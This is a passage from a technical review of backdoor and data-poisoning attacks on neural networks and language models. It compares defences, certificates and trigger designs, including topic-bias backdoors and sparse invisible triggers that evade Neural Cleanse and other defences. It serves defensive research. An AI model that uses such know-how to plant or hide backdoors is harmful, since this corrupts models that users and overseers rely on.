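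The experiments can't distinguish these results from ordinary adversarial examples, because the paper reports how clean networks respond to the original triggers but not to the new search. The paper's argument that alternative triggers must exist is an explanation, not the proof its abstract claims, because it relies on measurements of the last layer and on what the authors expect in high dimensions.

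The alternative triggers are also less convenient for an attacker. Each one works on only one image, and computing it requires the model's weights, whereas anyone can put a sticker on a stop sign. The paper leaves the search for a single alternative that works on many images to future research.

### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature's strength by how much its training examples help the model on other examples with the feature. For a feature φ, the feature output g(k) is the model's average output on an example with φ when the training set contains exactly k other examples with φ. "Output" here means the margin by which the model prefers the label in the data set, which for a poisoned image is the attacker's label. The strength is the effect of adding one more example:

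s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

If the average margin on images with a red square is 1.00 after training on 100 such images and 1.03 after training on 101, the red square's strength at 100 images is 0.03. A feature like "contains sky" would have a strength close to zero, because the model learns very little from one more picture with sky.

One of the defence's two assumptions is that, if p training examples contain the trigger, the trigger's strength at some fixed fraction of p (mostly a half in the experiments) exceeds that of every other feature with p examples by at least δ. This is plausible for a successful backdoor, because the output must be low with no poisoned examples and high with p of them. The strength must therefore be large somewhere in between, though not necessarily at the chosen fraction.

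The other assumption is that each training example adds a fixed amount, its weight, to the model's output on a given example. The model's output is then roughly the sum of the weights of the examples it trained on. Let e be the mean squared error of this approximation. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the strength of a feature is then approximately

(average weight of examples with the feature) − (average weight of examples without it),

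where the weights measure effects on examples with the feature. The poisoned examples are thus the group whose members help one another most. If

δ > 2pC√e · n^¼,

where n is the number of training examples and C is a constant, they are the unique best group of size p, and an exhaustive search would find them.

This condition requires an extremely accurate approximation, because δ has to exceed about 22,400 × C√e when n = 50,000 and p = 750. Khaddaj and colleagues check their assumptions by measuring how well estimated strengths distinguish poisoned from clean examples, which is a weaker test than checking the inequality.

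The algorithm they ran also differs from the one in the theorem. Finding the best group is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and the defender doesn't know p. They therefore tried several group sizes and started from 1,000 random groups for each, swapping examples in and out as long as this improved the group. They scored each example by how often it ended up in these groups, then removed the top-scoring 10% (20% in one experiment).

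This shortcut loses accuracy. In one dirty-label experiment, the scores from the search ranked a random poisoned example above a random clean one 74% of the time, compared with 98% for estimates calculated from the true list of poisoned examples.

The defence nevertheless worked against all eight attacks tested on CIFAR-10. It raised the share of triggered images that the networks classified correctly from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%, about the same as for clean images. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. With spectral signatures as the defence, the networks classified only 14% of triggered images correctly under one of the attacks.

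A rival defence, which assumes that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones, did slightly better against six of the eight attacks. On the other two, both clean-label attacks, it reached 82% and 71%, compared with 84% and 85% for the strongest-feature defence. The evidence for the theory is therefore good, but it doesn't show that the strongest-feature defence is clearly better than its rival. Each experiment also required training 100,000 networks to estimate the weights.

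Too much poison can violate the main assumption. In the experiment with the most extreme result, 5% of the data was poisoned, and the trigger's strength was almost zero because a random half of the training set already contained so many triggered images that adding more made no difference. Khaddaj and colleagues solved this by training on random 30% subsets, but they could search for the right fraction because they knew which examples were poisoned.

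Strong natural features are also a problem, and Khaddaj and colleagues give photographs of a rare dog breed as an example. The algorithm would still remove a tenth of the examples from a data set without an attack, and rare breeds would presumably be among them.

### A limited number of poisoned examples

Partition-and-vote certificates, such as Levine and Feizi's, make no assumption about the trigger. The defender sorts the training examples into separate groups by a fixed rule that depends only on the example, trains one model on each group, and classifies each new input by a vote among the models. A poisoned example added to the data goes into only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

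Suppose 60 of 100 models vote "horse", 31 vote "dog" and 9 vote for other classes. Each vote an attacker switches from "horse" to "dog" reduces the lead of 29 by two. After 14 switches, "horse" still wins by 46 to 45, and a fifteenth would reverse the result. The prediction is therefore safe against any 14 added examples. If the attacker alters existing examples, each may move from one group to another and affect two votes, so the guarantee covers only seven.

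The guarantee holds whether the trigger is a hat, a few pixels or a writing style, and it also covers clean-label poisoning. It fails only when there are too many poisoned examples. A certificate against m added examples requires at least 2m + 1 models, even if they all make the same prediction. To withstand the 250 poisoned examples that Tran and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a defender needs at least 501 models, each trained on about 100 photographs. These models would be very poor classifiers, and their predictions would rarely match.

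The certificate is also pessimistic, because it counts a model as compromised if its group contains even one poisoned example, although one example would rarely be enough to install a backdoor. Larger data sets should help. If attacks on language models continue to need only about 250 documents, as Souly and colleagues measured, 501 groups will be enough for a data set of any size, and each group will grow with the data. The defender would still have to train 501 models and find a way to combine the text they produce.

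Smoothing certificates limit the total size of the attacker's changes. The defender adds Gaussian noise to all the inputs, trains a model, and repeats this many times, again letting the models vote. If the attacker's changes are small compared with the noise, the noisy training sets look almost the same with or without the attack, so the vote can't change much. When a class wins a share q of the vote, its win is safe as long as the combined Euclidean length of all the changes is below

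σ × Φ⁻¹(q),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function. For q = 90%, the limit is 1.28σ.

Even a small patch exceeds this limit when it appears in many images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a 3-by-3 patch that changes each of its 27 colour values by 0.5 has a length of about 2.6. Across 250 images the combined length is about 41, so σ would have to be about 32, and noise that large would make the photographs unrecognisable. Smoothing is therefore better suited to very faint triggers, and changed labels need a separate argument.

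### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In work presented at the theory conference STOC in 2025, Goldwasser and colleagues make their assumption about the correct function. Christiano and colleagues credit them with efficiently handling functions that are close to linear or polynomial.

A standard technique called random self-reduction shows why such structure helps. Suppose each input x is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 1,020, with all lists equally common, and the correct answer f(x) is a weighted sum of the numbers, reduced to its remainder after division by 1,021. A backdoored model gives wrong answers on 1% of inputs, including every triggered one. To find the answer for x, the defender picks a random list r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts:

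f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

Each query on its own is a completely random input, so it triggers the backdoor or runs into any other error at most 1% of the time. The result is correct at least 98% of the time, even if x itself contains the trigger. If the defender repeats this five times and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error is below one in 10,000.

Polynomials work similarly but need more queries. For a quadratic function,

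f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r).

Because the defender never has to find the backdoor, an undetectable one gives the attacker no advantage here, and neither does an unusual trigger.

The method fails when the task lacks the required structure. Adding random noise to a photograph of a horse produces something close to static, and no known equation relates the photograph's correct label to the labels of such images. The same is true of a film review. A defender could use the method only for the parts of a problem that simple formulas describe well.

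### Which came first, the theorem or the defence?

The 2025 evaluation by Abad and colleagues included spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse, but none of the strongest-feature, voting, smoothing or self-reduction methods. So the widely tested defences have the least theoretical support.

| Defence | Origin | What remains unproved or impractical |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Robust statistics supplied the method; the separation inside networks was an observation | Whether training must separate the groups |
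| Trigger inversion | A practical idea without a theorem; the 2026 explanation of alternative triggers came later | Whether the search finds the trigger, and whether removing it removes the backdoor |
| Strongest feature | Designed from a theorem | The theorem covers an exact search that nobody can run at scale |
| Partition and vote | Designed from a counting argument | The guarantee is complete, but only for few poisoned examples |
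| Smoothing | Designed from a theorem about Gaussian noise | The guarantee is complete, but only for small total changes |
| Removal without detection | Designed from a theorem | Photographs and ordinary text have no known structure of the required kind |

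## What the models predict for semantic triggers

The theorems describe a trigger as either a fixed change to the input or a yes/no function with certain properties. Applying them to a semantic trigger, such as a topic, a writing style or an object in a photograph, requires guessing which of those properties the trigger has. The predictions are therefore inferences, and most of the relevant experiments were run for other purposes.

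### Does a meaning shift every input the same way?

Wang and colleagues assume that a trigger shifts every input by the same vector. Rewriting sentences in biblical English might shift their embeddings this way, though the assumption doesn't describe the change to the text itself. Applied to embeddings, their theorem predicts that a style makes a good trigger if it moves every embedding by the same vector, in a direction along which the embeddings of clean sentences vary little.

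An uneven shift can cancel the benefit of low variance. Suppose clean embeddings have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and the style moves them by 4 on average. If every sentence moves by exactly 4, a cut halfway between the two groups leaves 2.3% of each on the wrong side. If the shifts themselves vary with a standard deviation of 2, independently of where a sentence started, the triggered group has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), about 2.24, and 18.6% of its sentences fall on the clean side of the same cut. This example goes beyond what Wang and colleagues prove, but it shows that one would have to measure how much the shift varies between sentences as well as its average.

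The theorem also assumes a fixed embedding. A network trained on poisoned data changes its embedding as it learns, so a clear direction in the finished network may be a result of the backdoor rather than the reason it was easy to install.

Some attackers don't treat a meaning as a single shift. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a set of paraphrases as the trigger. They share a subject, action, object and scene but differ in wording. A text encoder with frozen weights turns each paraphrase into a table of numbers with one column per token. Paraphrases of different lengths give tables of different sizes, so there is no obvious way to subtract one from another.

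Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They trained each language model with two backdoors, both of which made it comply with harmful requests. The triggers were inserted strings, the styles of the Bible and Shakespeare, and two sentence templates. For each trigger, they took 50 examples, subtracted the model's activations (its internal numbers) without the trigger from those with it, and averaged the differences. They then compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

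From the middle layers onwards, similarities were 0.8 to 1.0 between triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 between triggers of different types. So biblical and Shakespearean rewriting moved the average activation in almost the same direction.

This supports the prediction less than it appears to. An average hides how much the individual shifts differ. For example, (1, 5) and (1, −5) average to (1, 0), although neither input moved mainly in that direction. The shared direction may also represent the response rather than the style, since a random string and Shakespearean English have little in common as inputs, but here both led to harmful answers. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that similar outputs may affect the cosine similarity. Cosine similarity also doesn't measure how much clean activations vary along the direction, so the low-variance half of the prediction remains untested.

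The finding may still be useful to defenders. Iwahana and colleagues plant a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to respond safely to that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. They used 200 examples for each step and report that this greatly reduced the unknown backdoor's success in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models while keeping them useful. The defender needs to know what the attacker wants the model to do, but not which style triggers it. That requirement makes sense if the backdoors share a direction because they produce the same response.

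*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports another internal sign that different triggers share, this one in the attention heads, which determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token. In backdoored Llama 2 models, many heads attended to the prompt in nearly the same way when the trigger was present. The 99th percentile of the similarity between heads rose from 0.91 to 0.99 for an inserted trigger, and from 0.89 to 0.97 for the sentence template from *Hidden Killer*.

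Jin and colleagues suggest that the heads converge because the trigger is the simplest cue available. A sentence template is closer to a style than to an inserted word, so the convergence is some evidence that semantic triggers also have a measurable effect inside the model. But rewriting sentences to fit one template might make the heads more alike even without a backdoor. Running the same rewritten sentences through a clean model would show whether it does.

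### A phrase that switches the language

A meaning that ordinary text expresses all the time seems unlikely to have low variance. Language is an example, because a bilingual model must constantly distinguish French from English. Two studies of Gaperon, a family of French–English models, show how a backdoor can use that distinction. Gaperon's developers planted harmless three-word Latin phrases during pretraining. One makes the model switch from English to French, and another to German. These triggers are fixed phrases and only the behaviour is semantic, so the studies give indirect evidence about semantic triggers.

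Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested whether the model uses the same attention heads for the trigger phrases as for ordinary French and German. They took 1,000 English passages and made ten fake Latin phrases for each real trigger phrase, with the same number of tokens. They ran the model on a fake phrase, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real phrase, and measured how much more likely the correct French or German continuation became. They used these measurements to identify the ten heads that contributed most to the trigger's effect. They found the ten most important heads for ordinary French and German in a similar way, by comparing passages in those languages with English ones.

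The overlap, measured by the Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one), ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. This corresponds to three to six shared heads out of ten. The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average.

The overlap is therefore real, but "hijack" is a strong word for it because at least four of the ten heads differ. Disabling the shared heads made German text much harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the difference to the large amount of French in the training data, which makes French something like a default language.

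Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. At each layer, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the language from the activations. The probes classified ordinary French as French at every layer. After the trigger, they classified the activations as English through most of the middle and late layers, and switched to French only at the very end. But the trigger's signal was present at every layer, because corrupting the activations at the last token of the prompt in any layer disabled the trigger.

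The two accounts fit together if the signal joins the ordinary language components in the late layers. Kulumba and colleagues' probes miss the signal from layer 17 to layer 26, and the heads that stand out on both of Lasnier and colleagues' lists for French are in layers 27 and 30 of 32. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is orthogonal to the direction that separates French from English, but they concede that this direction is poorly defined in the layers where the probes miss the signal. They also trained the probes on only 30 pairs of sentences, in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

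If their interpretation is right, the Latin phrase is roughly the kind of trigger the statistical theory favours, because its signal starts in a part of the space that ordinary differences between languages do not affect. The signal for a trigger such as "the user writes in French" could not start there so easily, because the model would have to recognise French from features that routinely vary in clean data. The theory therefore predicts that this backdoor would need a larger shift or interfere more with normal behaviour. Neither study tests this kind of trigger.

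### Common topics fall outside the defendability theorem

Christiano and colleagues guarantee a defence only when the backdoor changes the model's answers on a very small share ε of ordinary inputs. Suppose one in 1,000 prompts to a chatbot concerns a certain politician, and the backdoor changes every answer about him. Then ε is at least 0.001. At that value, their lower bound on the defender's confidence exceeds 50% only if the VC dimension is at most 33, but a language model has billions of weights.

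Their main defence, training new models on the suspect model's answers, also becomes self-defeating. A sample of 200 answers has an 82% chance of containing none about the politician, but is far too small to train a language model from scratch. A million answers would include roughly 1,000 about him, and the new model would learn the bias from them. A defender could instead fine-tune a capable clean model on the 200 answers, which might work in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

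Topic triggers also violate the theorem's condition that the trigger be chosen at random, because an attacker who wants to smear a politician chooses him deliberately. One model may then be hostile to the politician because someone poisoned it, and another because its ordinary training data were hostile. If both give the same answers, a defender who sees only the model cannot tell whether it was poisoned.

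Christiano and colleagues also suggest a version of the game for functions with numerical outputs, which would suit a negativity score better than the yes/no version would. In the numerical version, ε limits the average squared change over ordinary inputs, while the change on the trigger must be at least 1. A backdoor that changes the score by 1 on one prompt in 1,000 still needs an ε of 0.001, so this version doesn't solve the problem.

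### Topics against trigger words

Das and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between topics and trigger words. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat to be negative or positive about abortion, OpenAI or Joe Biden. In the topic attacks, any prompt about the subject was a trigger, while in the word attacks the prompt also had to contain one or more chosen words, such as "truck" or "honestly".

Das and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5-nano, rate the negativity of the answers from 0 to 10, then divided the ratings by 10. The model without a backdoor scored 0.13 on all three subjects. The table gives the average negativity over the three subjects, calculated from their results, for different poisoning fractions.

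| Attack | Trigger | 5% | 33% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Several words together | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| EmbedX | Words with altered embeddings | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| VPI | Topic | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Topic | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Preference training (DPO) | Topic | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

Topic triggers produce more negative bias than word triggers, but most of that lead comes from VPI (Virtual Prompt Injection), which trains on answers by GPT-4, a more capable model than Llama 2. The other topic attacks used only text from Llama 2 itself. Across all settings, ordinary fine-tuning on a topic averaged 0.21, about the same as the word attacks.

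The highest score under preference training, 0.61 for Joe Biden at 5%, came from a model whose accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, had fallen from 46% to 21%. Guessing among four options would give 25%. The model was badly damaged, so its score is weak evidence of how well topics work as triggers.

VPI provides evidence that retraining can copy a bias. The attacker instructs GPT-4 to be negative about a subject, collects its answers, and trains the victim on them without the instruction. The instructed GPT-4 behaves like a backdoored model whose trigger is the subject, and the victim is in the position of a defender's new model. When 5% of the training prompts concerned the subject, the victim's negativity rose from 0.13 to 0.40. Ordinary fine-tuning at 5% left negativity at 0.13, so copying seems to depend heavily on the answers the new model learns from.

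A defence can avoid this problem by getting uncorrupted answers from outside the suspect model, and the results for the two defences in the study are consistent with this. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its activations change more smoothly from layer to layer. It often left VPI's negative bias largely in place and lowered MMLU scores. CleanGen compares the suspect model's word choices with those of a separate clean model and replaces suspicious ones. It worked better and reduced accuracy only slightly, but doubled the memory needed. However, the clean model in these tests was the original model that the attackers had fine-tuned, and few defenders could count on having such a perfect reference.

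The study can't show whether the models learned the intended condition. It rates negativity only on prompts about the target subject, and its only other test is MMLU, so a model that had become negative about everything could score well on both. This matters most at a poisoning fraction of 100%, the only level at which ordinary fine-tuning succeeded, because the training data there contain no normal answers.

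Despite that jump, the results don't support the prediction that the percentage of poisoned data matters for common triggers, or count clearly against it. VPI, which also uses topics, hardly changed with the percentage, while CBA, which uses words, became steadily stronger. The trigger words weren't rare either, since "honestly" and "truck" turn up in ordinary prompts.

They do point to a factor the formal models leave out, how hard it is to teach the attacker's response. The same topics and words that produced negative bias barely produced positive bias. The lowest average for any positive attack was 0.11, compared with 0.13 without a backdoor. Das and colleagues found that the original model considered their positive training texts less probable than the negative ones. A simpler explanation is that a score of 0.13 has little room to fall. Either way, a theory based only on the trigger would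 predict equal success in both directions.

### Easy to set off, hard to recognise

If Kaneko's theorem applies, a defender with enough labelled examples can reconstruct a semantic trigger like any other. The remaining difficulty is finding the examples, and how hard this is differs sharply between semantic triggers and secret phrases.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that correctly names the capital of Peru even if the user suggests Quito, but agrees with the user if the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". Nothing in the model's ordinary behaviour reveals this phrase, so a tester would have to guess it. If the trigger is instead a topic that comes up in one of every 1,000 ordinary prompts, a tester who tries 3,000 random prompts has a 95% chance of setting off the backdoor at least once.

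A tester who hits the trigger may not notice, because a slightly hostile answer about a politician looks like an opinion or an ordinary flaw. Kaneko's backdoored models, by contrast, gave a fixed hostile reply that anyone could recognise. If about one random prompt in a thousand hits the trigger, collecting 10,000 triggered examples, the number in Kaneko's test with styles, would take about ten million prompts. Someone who already suspects the topic can write prompts about it, so the hard part is suspecting the topic in the first place and deciding what an honest answer would look like.

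One could search for triggers by sending 20 prompts on each of 5,000 topics and rating the answers, which takes 100,000 queries. This defence should be possible but is untested. It would catch a strong bias about a listed topic more easily than a mild one, and a condition such as "the user sounds discouraged" might not be on any list.

Even good examples may point to a different condition from the one the attacker intended. Kaneko's style backdoors fired on 76% of inputs in the trigger style and 18% of others. At those rates, if one input in 1,000 had the style, only about 0.4% of the inputs that set off the backdoor would have it. A defender who collected every hostile reply would learn what the model responds to, which is what matters for protecting users, but little about what the attacker intended.

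Models often learn a broader condition than the attacker planted. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the original trigger also activated backdoors in Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Kulumba and colleagues found something similar in Gaperon, where the three Latin words worked at least 96% of the time in five of their six possible orders and 70% of the time in the reverse order. Scrambling the tokens within and across words removed the effect.

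With topics, the opposite may happen. Most prompts about Joe Biden presumably contain his name, so a model trained on them might learn to react to the name rather than the subject. The backdoor would then have a token trigger, which is much easier for a defender to find. Testing for this would require prompts that describe him without naming him, and others that mention his name in passing. The varied paraphrases in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* should make the model less likely to learn this shortcut, because the wording changes while the meaning stays the same.

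### Triggers that never appear in training

A model can also generalise to a trigger that its training data never contained. Suppose an attacker trains a model to misbehave when a question concerns Milan, Naples, Turin or any of a hundred other Italian cities, but leaves out Rome. If the model learns the condition "Italian city", questions about Rome will set off the backdoor even though a search of the training data for Rome finds nothing suspicious.

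This breaks Kaneko's assumption that training inputs and the inputs on which the backdoor must work come from the same distribution. A defender who reran the training on similar examples might well get a copy that reacts to Rome, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this because it covers mistakes only on inputs like the training data.

The other theorems about poisoning have the same gap. They keep the trigger the same in training and testing or, in Flynn and colleagues' case, vary only its strength. Khaddaj and colleagues' strongest-feature defence looks for a feature that the poisoned examples share. It could find "Italian city" and remove those examples, but it could not find Rome.

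Two kinds of guarantee can still apply to semantic triggers. Partition-and-vote certificates depend on how many training examples the attacker altered, regardless of what the model learns from them. Christiano and colleagues' game doesn't involve training data, so it still applies if the trigger is random and ε is small enough, though questions about Rome are probably too common to meet the condition on ε.

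### Objects in photographs

Physical objects resemble topics in some ways, but an attacker can choose one as rare as necessary. A particular pair of purple sunglasses almost never appears in ordinary photographs, so using it as the trigger allows a tiny ε and hardly affects clean accuracy. Glasses in general appear constantly, so a trigger of "any glasses" would change the model's answers for a large share of the people photographed. That trigger should fail as a hidden backdoor and also fall outside the defendability theorem.

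Chen and colleagues' early experiments on face recognition suggest that an object doesn't need to produce a constant shift in pixel space to work as a trigger. Their purple sunglasses needed only about half as many poisoned images as the blended patterns, although blending should come closer to a constant shift. But the triggers also differed in size, contrast and position. Sunglasses may also be closer to a fixed patch than most objects are, because the eyes are usually in about the same place in face photographs.

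Hats vary a lot from picture to picture, but the hats that Khaddaj and colleagues pasted onto pictures of cats still worked as a trigger. This fits the idea that a network can turn varied pictures of an object into a consistent internal feature. However, a successful attack doesn't show that the feature is a single direction, or that clean photographs vary little along that direction.

A successful attack also does not show which object the network has learned to recognise. An attacker who uses a red hat as the trigger may get a backdoor that responds to any hat, or to any red patch above a face. Chen and colleagues' check with a different pair of glasses is the right kind of test. A similar test for the red hat would include other hats, other red objects and the same hat lying on a table.

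## What the models predict for sparse triggers

Sparse triggers fit the statistical models better than semantic triggers do, because an attacker can often add nearly the same small change to every input. But the models don't account for how many coordinates the change alters.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, here scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose one trigger raises four of them by 0.5, and another raises all of them by about 0.018. Both triggers have a Euclidean length of 1, but they differ on other common measures of size.

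| Measure | Four values raised by 0.5 | All values raised by 0.018 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | 1 | 1 |
| Number of changed values | 4 | 3,072 |
| Sum of the changes | 2 | 55 |
| Largest single change | 0.5 | 0.018 |

If clean photographs varied equally in both directions, the two triggers would be equally strong under the theories of Wang et al. and Flynn et al.

A model of how well a trigger works does not predict how well it evades defences, which would treat these two triggers very differently. Neural Cleanse, the best-known form of trigger inversion, compares classes by the sum of the changes. By that measure the second trigger is 28 times as large as the first, so it may not stand out from the changes that clean classes need. A search that lets each value change by at most 8/255, about 0.031, could find the second trigger but not the first.

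Tests of Neural Cleanse show a weaker contrast. Abad and colleagues tried it on four networks in their 2023 comparison of image triggers. When the trigger was a small green square, it flagged three of the four networks and identified the right target class in two. It flagged two networks with WaNet's warping and three with SSBA, which makes a different faint change to each image, but it never singled out the target class for either of these dense triggers.

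Real photographs vary by different amounts in the two directions. Suppose each colour value has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the average correlation between two values is 0.25. If the dense trigger raises all values equally, it brightens the picture. The standard deviation in that direction is about 6.9, so a trigger of length 1 moves a photograph by only 0.14 standard deviations. If the sparse trigger changes four uncorrelated values, the standard deviation in its direction is 0.25, so a trigger of the same length moves the photograph by four standard deviations. The theory then strongly favours the sparse trigger. The order could be reversed if the dense trigger were a fine checkerboard, which photographs rarely resemble.

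### Pixels that hardly vary

The same reasoning predicts that a tiny change can work if it affects a pixel that hardly varies. Suppose a corner pixel has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a central pixel has a standard deviation of 0.25. Changing the corner pixel by 0.04 shifts it by four standard deviations. Changing the central pixel by four standard deviations requires a change of 1, the whole available range.

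Some results from Abad and colleagues bear on this, though they did not set out to test it. They pasted squares with sides of 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width into the corners or the middle, and poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the training data. On handwritten digits, white squares in the corners worked and black ones did poorly. The corners are already black, so a black square there changes almost nothing.

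The results in the middle of the image, where the pen strokes vary, fit the prediction. Squares smaller than 8% had a success rate of about 10% there on most networks. A model without a backdoor would score about the same, because one image in ten already belongs to the target class.

TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, gave the opposite result. Squares in the corners mostly failed, while squares in the middle worked. Abad and colleagues suggest that the objects in these photographs are less well centred than in the other collections. That might remove the corners' advantage, but it doesn't obviously explain why the middle worked better.

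The training method may be part of the reason. Abad and colleagues started from pretrained networks and kept most layers fixed. The retrained layers received only the fixed layers' features, so the relevant variance is that of those features. A corner pixel that hardly varies may still have little effect on them. Nobody has tested this explanation.

### Size, position and colour

When the trigger is a square of one colour, the Euclidean length of the change it makes to the image grows roughly in proportion to the square's side. Widening the square from 6% to 8% of the image's width therefore increases that length by about a third. In one CIFAR-10 test with 1% poisoning, this raised the attack success rate on ResNet from 40% to over 90%. The theory predicts an increase, but its bounds are too loose to predict such a steep one.

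Dense, faint triggers needed more poison than squares in the same study. At a poisoning fraction of 2%, the best success rates were 99% for squares, 90% for SSBA and 59% for WaNet. At 0.5%, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet 12%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because the squares were also far more visible.

Later studies show that size alone isn't enough. *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* (2024) tested models that learn new classes from a handful of images. Widening a plain patch from 6 to 26 pixels, on images 84 pixels wide, raised success only from 33.3% to 37.8%. With an optimised pattern, the same increase raised success from 36.6% to 99.1%. The pattern, which is part of the trigger's direction, therefore mattered much more than the patch's size.

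Other attacks were less sensitive:

- *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (2024) reports that its attack worked in six positions and at four sizes, from 15 to 30 pixels wide.
- In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025), larger triggers generally worked better, but attacks that made an object disappear succeeded every time at every size.
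- *BadDet+* (2026), also about object detectors, found that a trigger's colour and visual complexity had little effect on its success.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the others, because a larger trigger can't do much better if the smallest one tested already succeeds almost every time.

*Color Matters* (2026), which used masks and sunglasses as triggers in a hair-colour classifier, found that colour did matter. In both directions, the mask closer in colour to the target class succeeded more often. When the attacker wanted black hair classified as blond, a white mask succeeded 91.7% of the time and a black one 84.7%. When the attacker wanted blond hair classified as black, the rates were 99.9% for the black mask and 91.3% for the white one.

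Flynn and colleagues' theorems exclude this effect by assuming that the trigger is nearly orthogonal to the difference between the classes. A white mask probably violates this assumption, because it lightens the image, as blond hair does. The mask might therefore shift the output of even a classifier trained only on clean data slightly towards "blond", so the backdoor would need to add a smaller shift.

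### A limit on pixels and a limit on each change

A bright square is sparse but easy to see, while most invisible triggers change nearly every pixel. Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, looked for a trigger that is both sparse and invisible. They wrote the task as an optimisation problem. The goal is the change t that makes a model trained on the poisoned data most likely to output the target label, subject to

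number of changed pixels ≤ k and largest single change ≤ ε.

Solving this exactly would mean training a new model for every candidate, so they used one clean, already trained model as a stand-in.

The experiments used a poisoning rate of 1% and set ε to 8/255. The limit k was 100 of 1,024 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 1,600 of 16,384 on VGGFace2, a face dataset. The table gives the success rates for ResNet-18.

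| Trigger within the same two limits | CIFAR-10 | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Optimised values without optimised positions | 88.5% | 27.8% |
| Optimised positions and values | 97.6% | 96.2% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the two limits also keep the trigger's Euclidean length below about 0.54, so an effective sparse trigger can be short. The results on face images show that the choice of pixels matters.

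The chosen pixels don't match the prediction about corners. They lay where the target class's object usually appears, such as on the fuselage and wings for "airplane", and presumably vary a lot. But the search looked for changes that push a clean model towards the target class, and the theorems don't cover such changes, for the same reason they don't cover the white mask. The main results also give no success rate for this trigger on a clean model, so they don't show how much of the 97.6% comes from an ordinary adversarial example.

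In another experiment, Gao and colleagues kept the training trigger fixed and used a stronger version at test time, which raised the success rate. Flynn and colleagues' formula predicts this, because a stronger test trigger raises the score of a triggered input without changing the classifier.

### How it fared against defences

Gao and colleagues tested seven defences.

| Defence | What it does | Result |
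|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Mixes an image with others and checks whether the prediction is suspiciously stable | Clean and triggered images looked alike |
| Anti-backdoor learning | Picks out suspicious training examples by their loss and unlearns them | Attack success fell to 23% in one of four tests and stayed between 75% and 97% in the others |
| Fine-pruning | Removes parts of the network that clean images rarely activate | The backdoor survived on CIFAR-10; on faces it weakened only after heavy pruning that also ruined clean accuracy |
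| Scale-Up | Amplifies pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same | Caught 58% and 40% of triggered images in two CIFAR-10 networks, with about 21% false alarms, but only 2% to 3% on faces |
| SentiNet | Looks for a small region that controls the prediction | Found no useful region |
| Neural Cleanse | Searches each class for an unusually small trigger | Missed the backdoor |
| MNTD | Trains a classifier to recognise backdoored models | Scored 0.57, where 0.5 is chance |

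Neural Cleanse's failure is surprising because this trigger is small even by the defence's own measure. Changing 100 pixels by at most 8/255 in each of three colours gives a sum of at most 9.4, compared with 13.5 for a nine-pixel patch that changes each value by 0.5. The defence's assumption that the trigger is small was therefore correct, and Gao and colleagues think the search failed to find the right pixels.

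Their optimisation problem doesn't refer to any defence. They chose the limits to make the trigger hard for people to notice and easier to use in the physical world. In a small survey, 20 people tried to pick the poisoned image out of five and were right 23% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. No theorem connects the two limits to automated detection, so success against these seven defences doesn't predict the result against another. The theory also doesn't explain why anti-backdoor learning worked on one CIFAR-10 network and failed on the other.

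*TooBad* (2026) applies the same pair of limits to diffusion models, which generate images from random noise. The aim is to make noise containing the trigger resemble ordinary Gaussian noise. This is closer to a theory of evasion because it specifies the difference a defender might look for, but the limits themselves are still a practical choice.

### Traces in the frequency domain

In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) used the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, to find a property that many triggers share. Higher-frequency waves describe sharper changes across the image. In natural images, the strength of a wave falls roughly with the square of its frequency, so a wave with 16 times the frequency is about 256 times weaker.

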